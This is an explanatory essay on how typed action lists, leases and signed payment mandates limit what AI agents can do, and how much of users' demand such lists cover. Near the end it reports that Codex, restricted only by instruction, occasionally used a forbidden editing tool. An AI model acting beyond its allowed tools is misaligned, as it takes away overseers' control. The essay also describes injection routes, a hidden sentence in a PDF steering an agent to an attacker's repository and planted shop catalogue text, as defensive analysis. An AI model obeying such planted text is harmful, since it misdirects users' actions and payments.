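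Next, a language model proposes leases. A lease is a short-lived permission for a particular operation, and it specifies the operation's arguments, a budget and an expiry. In this task, one lease permits a single call to `create_issue` in `org/proj` and expires after that call. It also points to the words in the user's request that name the repository.

A deterministic checker, with no language model in it, accepts the lease only if the user's words support the repository field and the user authorised every action the lease permits. A lease for `attacker/repo` fails because that name appears only in the PDF. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent's lease can only be narrower.

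The system enforces accepted leases by checking each tool call before it takes effect and by having the operating system restrict the files, programs and network connections the agent can use. The text of the issue gets less protection. The model may write it from the PDFs, so the attacker's hidden sentence could still appear in an issue in the right repository.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying events from four existing benchmarks. It accepted nothing unsafe among 3,746 security-sensitive events. In a set of tasks modelled on a customer-service benchmark, it covered all 3,813 harmless actions. When they merged all four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. When they merged only two sources, it wrongly accepted between 43% and 50% in the three pairs for which they give figures. The checker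 therefore seems to block unsafe events mainly because it keeps the sources separate.

They also wrote seven multi-step workflows. A policy that tested conditions without tracking sources wrongly accepted all seven, and a set of independent guards wrongly accepted five. The guards had the same weakness as a check on single calls, since none had the whole record.

These results come from replayed events, not live agents under attack. Zheng and colleagues leave several things to future work, including the delay the checks add and attackers who adapt to the labelling or the writing of leases. Their method also relies on the user having selected files and named a destination. A condition such as "unless it clashes with Maya's recital" does neither, and IntentCap's structured fields have no obvious place for it.

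### Intent compilation

Armesto and Kolb focus more on incomplete requests. They propose "intent compilation", which would turn a partly specified purpose into written rules that bind the agent. The name comes from compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run.

They describe a task as e = (u, x, A, R, P, h₀), where u is the request, x its context, A the set of available actions, R the evidence, P the policy in force and h₀ the history so far. A task is closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are settled in advance, as in chess, and open to the extent that someone has to settle them during the task. The dentist request is open because the agent has to work out what "unless" covers and whether it may accept a late fee.

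The compiler would write four "contracts", covering what the request means, which evidence counts, which methods the agent may use and who has the authority to act. For "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting", the first contract might require arrival before the meeting. The second could limit the agent to airline prices less than 15 minutes old, and the third could require it to hold a fare before anyone buys a ticket. The fourth could let the agent act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra cost is at most 200.

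A closure gap measures how much a contract leaves unsettled. For contract i it is:

C_i = 1 − Pr(ρ_i = 1 | h, K)

Here K is the set of contracts, h is the history, and ρ_i equals 1 if contract i is specific enough for the action. If there is an 80% chance that the meaning of the dentist request is clear enough to act on, the gap in meaning is 0.2. The best response depends on which gap is largest. An agent can ask the user about meaning, look up missing evidence, or refer a question of authority to someone who has that authority.

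The agent may act without asking if the probability that an action satisfies all four contracts reaches a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. For example, if an action has a 95% chance of satisfying each contract and these chances are independent, it has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of satisfying all four. This may be enough for moving a dental appointment but not for buying a flight.

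Armesto and Kolb present their claims as hypotheses and haven't tested them. The main one is that on very open tasks, closing the largest gap gets an agent to an authorised action more efficiently than longer reasoning does, while on nearly closed tasks longer reasoning works better. They propose experiments that would change one contract at a time, for example by giving the agent a role that lets it draft a message but not send it. Nobody can observe ρ_i directly, so an agent would have to estimate it from signs such as repeated clarification questions. Both researchers are executives at Taller Technologies and cite the company's systems as illustrations.

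They claim that compilation moves ambiguity to a place where someone can inspect it, not that it removes the ambiguity. If a request leaves out the time of a meeting, for instance, the contract can have an entry that tells the agent to ask for it.

### Payment mandates

The closest thing to a deployed version of this idea is in online payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a mandate, a typed statement of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, but that doesn't show how many people have bought anything this way. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many consumers still hesitate to let agents spend their money.

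AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent writes two "open" mandates, one listing the acceptable shoes and shops and the other setting limits on the payment. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not use a language model, shows them to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and leaves.

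When the price drops, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket. The shop and the company that supplies the card details use ordinary code to check these against the open mandates, and refuse the purchase if it breaks a constraint. A user who is present at the time of purchase can instead approve the final basket directly.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight types of constraint on the payment, including permitted payees, a price range, a range of dates and a total budget. The budget covers all payments made under the mandate, so the software that checks it has to keep a running total. With a budget of $1,000 and monthly payments of $100, the eleventh payment fails. Under AP2, an agent should also not sign overlapping purchases under the same open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the earlier one. Otherwise two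 baskets could each satisfy a mandate that the user meant for one pair of shoes.

The vocabulary for the goods is much smaller. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has only two constraints, one for permitted merchants and one for permitted items and their quantities. An earlier version had a field for ordinary language, which in AP2's sample contained "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", while the fields for merchants and product codes were empty. Ordinary code can't check whether shoes are cool. The new constraints have no field for ordinary language, so the agent has to turn the phrase into product codes before the user signs. The shop can then check the purchase, but only because someone has already decided which shoes count as cool.

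The documentation also gives the example of a request for two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for at most $1,000. The mandates can express the number of tickets and the price limit but have no constraint for closeness to the stage. The agent would have to list acceptable tickets by code, possibly before the venue has published any codes. Developers can define new constraints if they specify a type, a schema and a way to evaluate them, so ticket sellers could add one for seating areas, much as Singh's communities would add a message type. Without such a constraint, a merchant who is unsure can ask the user to return and confirm.

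### When the list contains the mistake

IntentCap and AP2 both have a language model help write the permissions that ordinary software enforces. If the model misreads the user, the software may enforce the mistake, as with MENTOR's mistranslated rules. Suppose someone wants trainers in a men's size nine and the agent writes women's size nine in the mandate. The shop confirms that the basket matches the mandate, the signatures are all valid, and the payment goes through, so the user receives the wrong shoes.

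*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides an agent's payment into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. The mistake about the shoes happens between intent and authorisation, before the user has signed anything. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explicitly excludes how the agent determines what the user wants. It also states that the constraints let a verifier check a purchase against the user's intent, which is too strong, because the verifier can check the purchase only against what the agent wrote and the user signed.

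*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says AP2's chain of signed mandates resolves the questions of authorisation and authenticity. The chain shows what the user approved, but not whether the user understood it or whether it matched the original request. It may leave a user the agent misunderstood worse off, because the mandates can be used as evidence in a dispute. Someone who signed for the women's nine will find it harder to blame the agent.

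IntentCap limits the damage from a misreading but doesn't detect it. Since L ⊆ A, a mistaken lease can permit only actions that the user authorised, though these may include some the user didn't want. Few unwanted actions are possible if the user has selected two files and named one repository, but many are possible if the user has given the agent a whole calendar and explained the rest in a sentence.

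AP2 relies more on users, who should catch many obvious mistakes when they read the mandate. Omissions are harder to notice. A mandate for two tickets at up to $1,000 looks right, and the user may not realise that the stage has been left out. People who know the format well can also make mistakes. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its own example gives 100.50.

A list that changes with every task also needs a new review each time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned about tired reviewers. A clinic with three fixed actions can have experts review them once, and a correction helps every patient. A mistake in a one-off list affects fewer people, but the user may be the only person with a chance to spot it.

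Armesto and Kolb want the agent to ask when the meaning is unclear. This works only if the model detects the ambiguity. A model that confidently assumes the women's size will estimate a small gap and won't ask. They accept that such estimates may be miscalibrated and propose counting both an agent's unauthorised actions and its unnecessary questions.

An attacker can also interfere when the model writes the list. To turn "cool red shoes" into product codes, a shopping agent probably has to read shops' catalogues, and a dishonest shop could plant text there that gets its own product onto the list. Every later check would then pass, unless the user noticed the product on the trusted surface. IntentCap prevents such substitution for destinations by requiring support in the user's own words. But users rarely know product codes, so applying the same rule to shoes would limit the agent to shoes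 the user had already picked out.

Suchman's objection also applies to a mandate that a user signs in advance. Some people who ask for "cool" shoes find out what they mean by "cool" only when they see a few pairs. They can instead wait and approve the final basket, but then they have to be there when the agent buys the shoes.

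## How much of what users ask for a list covers

Writing and reviewing a new list for each task is worth the effort only if a list written in advance would miss much of what users ask for. A fixed list could work even if people can want endlessly many things, as long as most of their requests fall into a few common types. Voice assistant companies relied on this pattern for about a decade.

### Intents and slots in voice assistants

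Older voice assistants turned speech into text, picked an intent from a list and filled in its slots, which are blanks for details such as a name or a time. For example, a developer writing a clinic's skill, an add-on for Amazon's Alexa, might define an intent called `MoveAppointment` with sample phrases such as "move my {appointment} to {day}". When a patient says "move my check-up to Tuesday", a classifier chooses `MoveAppointment`, and the software puts "check-up" and "Tuesday" in the slots. The clinic's code then changes the booking.

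Early Alexa skill developers had to anticipate exact phrases and keep long lists of them, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. Users had to remember to say "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [do something]". *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) found that skills had an average of 8.6 sample commands, averaging about six words each.

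Apple wrote much of the list of intents for SiriKit, a framework that dates from 2016 and groups intents into domains such as messaging, payments and workouts. Apple's *Siri*, a page of design guidance, says the app and Siri first agree on what a request means. If a user wants to message Amy and knows several Amys, Siri asks which one. The app then confirms the details if necessary and performs the task. For a task outside Apple's list, such as ordering a meal, a developer could define a custom intent, but Siri would recognise it only if the user said a preset phrase exactly.

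Apple focused on a few tasks because most apps offer many actions but people regularly use only a handful. Customers of a coffee app, for example, mostly order coffee and only occasionally look for a new branch. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the logs of one Alexa user with Down syndrome. Music and device control accounted for most of the evening peak, and use didn't decline over time. The logs cover only one person, but most smart speaker owners probably wouldn't be surprised by the pattern.

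A log of successful commands records only requests that the list already allows. Apple removed ride booking and several other domains from Siri with iOS 15, and 9to5Mac's *Some Siri commands for third-party apps will stop working with iOS 15* reported that Siri would reply that it couldn't handle such requests. Successful ride bookings through those intents would then have dropped to zero, although people presumably still wanted to book rides.

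### What changed with language models

In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses LLMs to interpret requests. Developers no longer have to map phrases to intents. They expose their services through APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, and the model chooses which calls to make. It can also make several in a row, as in Amazon's example of a user who asks Alexa+ to reserve a table for lunch and share the plan with a friend. The actions are still typed, but an LLM has replaced the classifier that chose among them.

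Alexa+ connects to tens of thousands of services and devices, but Amazon also taught it to operate websites as a person would because, it said, some companies have no public API, or none that can "handle every action a customer would like to take". An agent can do most of this with a short list of actions such as clicking and typing. Such a list covers so much mainly because it restricts very little, since typing accepts any text.

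Google's assistant went through a similar change. In its *Gemini for Home* announcement, Google says the assistant can now handle complex requests with exceptions, which it calls "a huge user request". The "unless" in the dentist request is such an exception. Google doesn't say how many people asked, but the remark suggests that users of the older assistant often ran into this limit.

Amazon's figures suggest that common requests were a smaller part of what people wanted from Alexa than the old logs implied. By early 2026, according to Amazon (2026), people were using Alexa+ more than twice as much overall and had moved from "simple, formulaic requests" to more complex ones. In an earlier announcement, Amazon reported three times the purchases and five times the recipe requests. Amazon also says that customers continued to rely on Alexa as they always had. These are Amazon's claims about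 its own product, and many early users had asked to try it, so they may have been unusually keen.

Apple kept more of the list. In June 2026 it announced Siri AI, a version of Siri rebuilt around language models. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reported that developers had two to three years to move from SiriKit to a newer framework, App Intents. Under App Intents, each app declares its own actions, and the operating system can read these declarations without opening the app. Apple encourages developers to match their actions to schemas it has defined. Its *App schema domains* lists 13 domains that work with Siri, including calendar, mail and maps. Eight more, including spreadsheets and word processing, work only in the Shortcuts app.

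Some developers soon found that their apps didn't fit the schemas. On Apple's developer forum, one asked about an app with actions such as adding a "visit log" to a contact. An Apple engineer answered that an app can offer Siri up to ten of its own intents. Another reply explained that these depend on set phrases, while the new language abilities work through the schemas. A third participant wanted users to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4" and called the lack of a schema a serious limitation. That request is precise and the model would have no trouble understanding it, but there is no listed action for it to call.

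### Requests that fit none of 150 intents

A missing action causes less trouble if the assistant detects that it is missing. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested how well classifiers did this. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking, and another 1,200 queries that fit none of the intents, such as "create a contact labeled mom" and "how are my sports teams doing". Crowd workers wrote the queries. Larson and colleagues considered unlisted requests inevitable because most users don't know exactly what a system can do.

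They tried three ways of detecting such requests. One added a 151st category and trained the classifier on examples of unlisted queries. Another rejected any query for which the classifier's estimated probability was too low. The third used one classifier to decide whether a query was on the list and a second to choose the intent. These are some of the results, including the best detection rate in the study:

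| Classifier and method | Correct intent, listed queries | Unlisted queries detected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra category, 100 unlisted examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, probability threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra category, 250 unlisted examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra category, 250 unlisted examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

BERT was an early language model, and Rasa is a toolkit for building chatbots. At the rates in the first row, if 100 of 1,000 requests were unlisted, BERT would mishandle about 28 of the 900 listed requests and miss about 60 of the unlisted ones. The unlisted requests, a tenth of the total, would account for about two thirds of its mistakes.

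These scores are out of date, because current models are far more capable than BERT and probably much better at detecting when nothing on a list fits. Developers can now put the list in the prompt, as in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), which gave three open models the possible intents and a definition of "out of scope". *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a method that uses less compute by calling a language model only when a smaller classifier's prediction is uncertain.

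The 2025 tests with an enum of tool names suggest that small models still have this problem. Researchers were also still proposing new detection methods in July 2026, when *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) used CLINC150 and a set of banking queries with 77 intents.

Even perfect detection wouldn't increase coverage. The user would get a refusal instead of a wrong action, which is better but still doesn't create the contact for mom. CLINC150 doesn't measure coverage either, because the researchers chose what proportion of its queries would be unlisted (about 5%). Some later work discards these queries. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which keeps them, mentions two earlier studies that didn't. Studies that discard them can measure how well software sorts requests into a list, but not how many requests the list misses.

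### What people ask chatbots and agents to do

General chatbots give a better view of demand, because people can type anything into them. For its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February and sorted them by the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, down from 24% three months earlier. Some coding had moved elsewhere, coursework had fallen, and newer users were asking more about sports, products and home maintenance.

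Tasks were more concentrated among businesses and developers who connect to Claude through its API, with the top ten making up 33% of traffic, up from 28% in August 2025. This is consistent with Winograd's contrast between change orders and research, since companies often use the API for repetitive work such as answering billing questions. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small calls that each count as a separate task, so the 33% is a share of calls rather than of people's original requests.

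Almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in an earlier one. This could support fixed lists by suggesting that the variety of requests is limited, but the evidence is weakened because O*NET is itself a fixed list. A scheme that looks for the nearest O*NET task may well record a familiar one even when someone asks for help with something no occupation includes.

Counts of available tools are a poorer guide to demand, because programmers write the tools and naturally write many for themselves. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified 177,000 tools that developers had published for MCP and found that 67% were for software development and IT. Finance and business management accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads, so the supply of tools can differ a good deal from their use.

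### Categories and calls

Studies of AI agents' users usually sort requests into a few broad categories. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorts the free-form tasks its participants chose into nine categories, including information access, planning and scheduling, and security testing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) offers survey participants 12 purposes, such as debugging and trip planning. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people would hand to an agent, uses more specific descriptions, such as "Drafting messages, emails, or daily chat responses".

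The dentist request fits easily under planning and scheduling, and the apology fits under drafting messages. But no program could act on the category "planning and scheduling" alone. It would also need the appointment to move, the new time, the event to avoid and the message for the clinic. "Arrange a call with Sam" and "find a week when the whole choir can rehearse" belong to the same category but require quite different tool calls.

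A list can also cover everything by definition if it includes a catch-all category. The web-agent study has a miscellaneous category for underspecified commands and uncommon tasks, and the survey ends with "Other (please describe)". That option is sensible in a survey because participants can explain what they meant. An agent with an action called `other` would need a free-text field and something that could carry out whatever the user wrote there.

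CLINC150's intents are more specific, but classifiers are still scored only on the label. For "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way", the correct label is `text`. A phone also needs the recipient and the message to carry out the request, so it could text the wrong person even with the correct label.

*Optimally Summarizing Data by Small Fact Sets for Concise Answers* (2021) includes a rare measurement of how many user requests fit a format that software can execute. The researchers let the public ask Google Assistant about three datasets: a survey of programmers, flight statistics and the Democratic primaries. They examined the last 50 queries for each. Their system's typed query format could express about two thirds of the questions, excluding calls for help and similar remarks.

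Many of the failed queries asked for the highest or lowest value, or for a comparison, such as which of two airlines has more delays, and the format had no way to express these. Nobody asked for anything that needed the more complex features of a database language, so a few extra query types might have covered most of the remaining third. But a hundred and fifty queries to a narrow service can't show how well a list would cover requests about people's calendars and inboxes, which are longer and involve other people.

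### How quickly demand falls off

The value of a longer list depends on how quickly demand falls from common requests to rare ones. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people make 100,000 types of request and that demand is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common type is then half as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern. If a list contains the k most common types, the share of requests it covers is:

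(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000)

The lower sum is about 12.09. For k = 150 the upper sum is about 5.59, so the list covers 46% of requests.

| Types on the list | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
| 150 | 46% |
| 1,500 | 65% |
| 15,000 | 84% |
| 55,000 | 95% |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the list's length adds about 19 percentage points of coverage. The first 150 types are well worth writing, but raising coverage from 84% to 95% takes another 40,000. Even 150 is a lot for function calling, since OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

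The result depends heavily on the assumed curve. If demand fell as 1/rank², the top ten types would cover 94% of requests, and a short list would be enough for nearly everyone. Claude.ai's top ten tasks made up 24% of use in November 2025, which matches the first row of the table, but many other curves would give the same figure. An O*NET task is also much broader than a typed call, so the curve for executable requests is probably flatter than the one Anthropic measured.

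A list is less likely to cover a whole task when the task has many steps. If it covers each step of a ten-step task with an independent probability of 0.95, it covers all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To cover 95% of whole tasks, it would have to cover about 99.5% of steps. Real steps aren't independent, so a list that covers 95% of steps could completely cover anywhere from 50% of these tasks, if no task has more than one uncovered step, to 95%, if the uncovered steps all fall in the same few tasks. A shop's returns are probably near the top of that range, because the shop designed the whole procedure and can provide an action for each step.

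If an agent can combine actions, its list needs far fewer entries than there are types of request. The program for the dentist request used four listed commands, and the same four could schedule a haircut around a school run or a delivery for when someone is home. A list of 150 well-chosen actions may cover much more than 46% of requests. How much more depends on how many rare requests are new combinations of ordinary steps and how many need an unlisted step, such as setting the bass on a speaker.

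### Data that would settle the point

Companies with deployed assistants could answer much of this from their logs if they looked at failures as well as successes. The useful records are requests the assistant refused, requests users reworded, and tasks users gave up on and did by hand. Rewording can hide a failure. For example, someone might ask to set the bass to 4, get a refusal, and then say "turn the bedroom speaker down". The second request succeeds, but it isn't what the user wanted.

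Refusals would still understate the gap, because people stop asking for things that never work. A better sample would be requests to a general chatbot or a human assistant, where people can ask for anything. Researchers could ask each person what mattered in the request, then have two other people independently rewrite it using only calls from a given list and note what was lost. The two rewriters would need to know the list well. When Larson and colleagues wrote prompts meant to produce unlisted queries, about 31% of the resulting queries fit a listed intent or failed to qualify for some other reason.

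A count of what an assistant can do is no substitute for a sample of users' requests. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reports that the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on the new Siri, but his selection doesn't reflect how often people make each request.

Privacy makes such work harder but not impossible. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, used automated classifiers to produce totals without researchers reading the messages. Amazon could similarly compare what the same households asked for before and after they moved from the old Alexa to Alexa+. Amazon has published how much use grew, but not what share of the new requests the old intents could have expressed.

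Researchers would also have to record why each request failed. If most failures come from missing actions, as with the bass setting, designers can fix them by extending the list, and the remaining question is how long it has to be. If most come from conditions, tone and wishes the user hasn't yet worked out, many would remain even with a list ten times longer, as would follow from Suchman's argument.

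## What typed actions cost in finished tasks

An agent can fail at a request even when its list of permitted actions covers every step. If the clinic keeps turning down new times for the dentist appointment, the list may have no way to express "keep trying until the clinic accepts". Each attempt may then take another call to the model, until the agent reaches a limit or loses track of the condition. The model may also make mistakes in typed calls that it would avoid in ordinary text or code.

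These causes have different remedies. If the list can't express what a task requires, code or new actions would help. It may be enough to let the model reason before it fills in the fields if it struggles with the format, or to raise the budget if the agent runs out of model calls. Most experiments change all three of these things at once.

### Typed calls against code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced CodeAct, a framework in which agents act by writing Python, and compared it with having agents write their actions as text or JSON. The agents that wrote Python solved up to 20 percentage points more problems and took up to 30% fewer actions. For most models, Python did about as well as text or JSON, or better.

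Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison with 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model chooses the right functions and arguments. Each model did the tasks once with JSON calls and once with a Python script that called the same functions. These are some of the results:

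| Model | Correct with JSON calls | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Mean of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but JSON had a slightly higher mean. The other three models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they typed a backslash and the letter n instead of starting a new line, which crashed every script longer than one line. Without those three, the means are 78.0% for JSON and 82.3% for code. The paper's headline gain of 10.6 points for the GPT-5.6 family holds for two of its three versions, and the third gained 4.2 points.

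The functions in this test only returned their own arguments, so it measures how well models write calls rather than how many tasks they finish. This matters most in a further test of 52 tasks in which one call depends on the result of another. With code, six of the 14 models did better, including Claude Sonnet 5, which improved from 80.8% to 96.2%, and seven did worse. One task asked for the perimeter of a square whose side equals the circumference of a circle. The model that wrote code calculated the circumference itself, because the function would not return it. A model could not do the same when the missing result is something it can't calculate, such as whether a clinic will accept an appointment on Tuesday at ten.

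Patel and colleagues found one practical limit. When a task needed many independent calls in one reply, Claude Sonnet 5 issued all of them as typed calls up to 70. At 100 it never issued the full set this way, though it always did with code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 typed calls without trouble, so the limit applies to particular models, not to typed calls in general.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested whether models finished tasks in a mock company by checking the company's records after each attempt. The company had 42 tools, including a calendar, billing and customer support, and three open models each attempted 119 tasks. With plain typed calls, the model saw every tool's schema and every result. When it used code instead, it searched for tools, wrote a script and saw only what the script printed. In some runs, a small model first picked the few tools that seemed relevant.

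| Tasks completed | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed calls, all tools shown | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
| Typed calls, selected tools | 82.4% | 86.6% | 56.3% |
| Code, tools found by search | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Code, selected tools | 98.3% | 93.3% | 67.2% |
| Code, tools found by search, no notes on results | 97.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |

Code clearly helped Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance. Code also cut token use by 70% to 90%. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) used ten real MCP servers. According to Rai, it also found that code saved tokens and time but gave attackers more openings.

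When Nemotron saw only the selected tools, its success with typed calls rose by 20 points, to about the level it reached with code. This suggests that much of the shortfall with plain typed calls came from the long list of schemas in the prompt rather than from typing itself. Code still did better when both versions had selected tools, but Rai wrote the 119 tasks from only 21 templates. After he accounted for the shared templates, code's advantage remained statistically clear only for Qwen, on a measure that combines success with tokens and time.

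The last row shows a weakness of code. Rai had written notes on what each tool returns, such as a list or a record with named fields. Without these notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with typed calls. An agent that makes one call at a time gets each result before using it, but an agent that writes a program needs the form of the results in advance. For example, the program for the dentist request works only if each slot has a field called `start`.

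Agents can also use code execution alongside typed calls. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products, including a meeting scheduler. With typed calls alone, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, and every model succeeded on all three tries in fewer than 60% of the tasks. Code execution raised accuracy, but the share of tasks completed on all three tries stayed below 70%. The benchmark probably favours code, because a model with code and full database access wrote the tasks, and the designers wanted tasks that need real computation. Agents with code were still unreliable, so typed calls can't be the only obstacle.

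### Five habits of a robot agent

The largest recent gain for a leading model comes from robotics. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 700 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Two versions of the agent had the same basic actions for moving the arm, working the gripper and locating objects. They could also call a learned control policy, a separate model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One version issued typed calls and received three camera images after every movement, while the other wrote short Python programs and received images on request. Each attempt allowed 40 calls to GPT-6 Astra, or 100 for the longest tasks.

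The "14% Higher Success Rate" in the paper's title is a relative increase, from 63.1% to 71.7%, or 8.6 percentage points. The title's 65% reduction in tokens covers input tokens on tasks that both versions solved. When Si and colleagues included failed attempts, the reduction ranged from about two thirds on one group of tasks to about a tenth on another.

They then read the programs and found five habits that don't fit into one typed call:

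| Habit | Example | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded chains | Move above the bowl, and grasp only if the arm got there | 19% |
| Retries | Run the learned policy again until the oven door is closed | 8% |
| Its own perception | Work out a block's position and angle from the camera's 3D points | 30% |
| Its own skills | Define a careful way to lower the arm, and use it again later | 2% define a skill, 7% use an earlier one |
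| Looking when needed | Request an image only if the task isn't finished | 20% |

An agent with typed calls can also check whether a movement worked or try it again, but each check or retry takes another model call. The typed tools also limited what the agent could perceive, because they returned only images, single points and simple statistics, whereas the program could read the raw 3D points and fit a shape to them.

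The agent also built skills that its tool list lacked. In one program it defined a function that lowers the arm in steps of 8 millimetres and halts if the arm misses its target, stops descending or drifts sideways. It then used the function in its next program. Typed calls could produce the same movements one by one, but the agent would have to decide on each step and could not save the procedure. About a third of the programs only took one step and looked at the result, much like a typed call.

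The failures show roughly how much the extra model calls mattered. The code version solved 96 tasks that the typed version failed, and the typed version solved 36 that the code version failed. In 52 of the 96, the typed version ran out of model calls. If a larger budget had let it solve all 52, its success rate would have been about 70.6%, close to the code version's 71.7%. That is an upper limit, since it might have failed some of them anyway. The code version might also have gained from a larger budget.

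In the other 44 tasks, the typed version gave up. Si and colleagues read both attempts at each task. In about a quarter, the learned policy worked in one attempt but not the other. In most of the rest, both versions met the same setback, such as a dropped object, and the code version wrote its own code to recover.

Camera images don't explain the gap. When Si and colleagues let the typed version request images instead of receiving them automatically, its success on one set of tasks fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. Written guidance had a large effect. On another set, without the learned policy, code led by 68.8% to 42.8%, but only by 66.4% to 60.4% when they removed the operating guides from both versions. They tested one model, once per task, in simulation, and compared the two interfaces as wholes.

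### Where structured actions helped

Coding agents provide the best evidence in the other direction. They usually change a file by giving line numbers or by replacing exact text. Text replacement fails if the spacing is slightly different or if the same text appears twice. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two structured actions instead. `readCode` retrieves a function or class by name. `editCode` inserts, replaces or removes one, and rejects any edit that would leave the file with invalid syntax.

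They tested six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects:

| Model | Solved with text editing | Solved with structured actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% |

GPT-5-nano improved most because its main problem was submitting empty changes, which it did on 233 of the 500 problems with text editing and on 36 with structured actions. For the three most capable models, failed edits fell by 76% to 88%, although GPT-5 solved only six more problems. On a second benchmark of 135 programming conversations, all six models improved, but four of them completed only one more task each.

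Kim and colleagues also removed each action in turn. Without `readCode`, Qwen3-32B solved only 8.2% of the problems, fewer than it solved with ordinary text editing. Without `editCode`, GPT-5-mini's score fell only 1.4 points, but its costs rose 38.7%. Finding the right place in the code seems to have mattered more than the form of the edit.

The result shows that a good typed action can beat a clumsy one, but it is weak evidence of how many tasks a restrictive list would leave unfinished. `editCode` has only three operations, but it accepts the new code as free text, so the model can still write any function. With this action, the model doesn't have to copy existing text exactly, which models do badly. Similarly, `reschedule` identifies an appointment by `event_id` instead of by a description.

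Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, instead took specialised actions away. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, each in three versions. The first had its usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, plus a command line. The second had the command line and some reading tools but no editing tools. The third had only `execute_code`, a tool that runs any program. The agents attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times each.

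| Agent and task | Change in pass rate with `execute_code` only | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computation | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Codex, computation | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Claude Code, repairs | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Codex, repairs | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

The comparison is with the cheaper of the other two versions. Only the two large cost savings are statistically significant, and none of the differences in pass rate is. In repairs, Claude Code wrote 40% more output without its editing tools because it had to write each edit as a script. Most of its extra cost came from failed attempts. On problems that all three versions usually solved, the difference shrank to 4.1%. Codex saved money by putting several lookups into one script and limiting how much text the script returned.

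Every version in this study could run code, since a command line can start a Python program. The study therefore shows that a capable coding agent loses little without its specialised actions, but not what it would lose if it had only those actions. Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues could restrict Codex only by instructing it, though it used the forbidden editing tool in fewer than 1% of cases.

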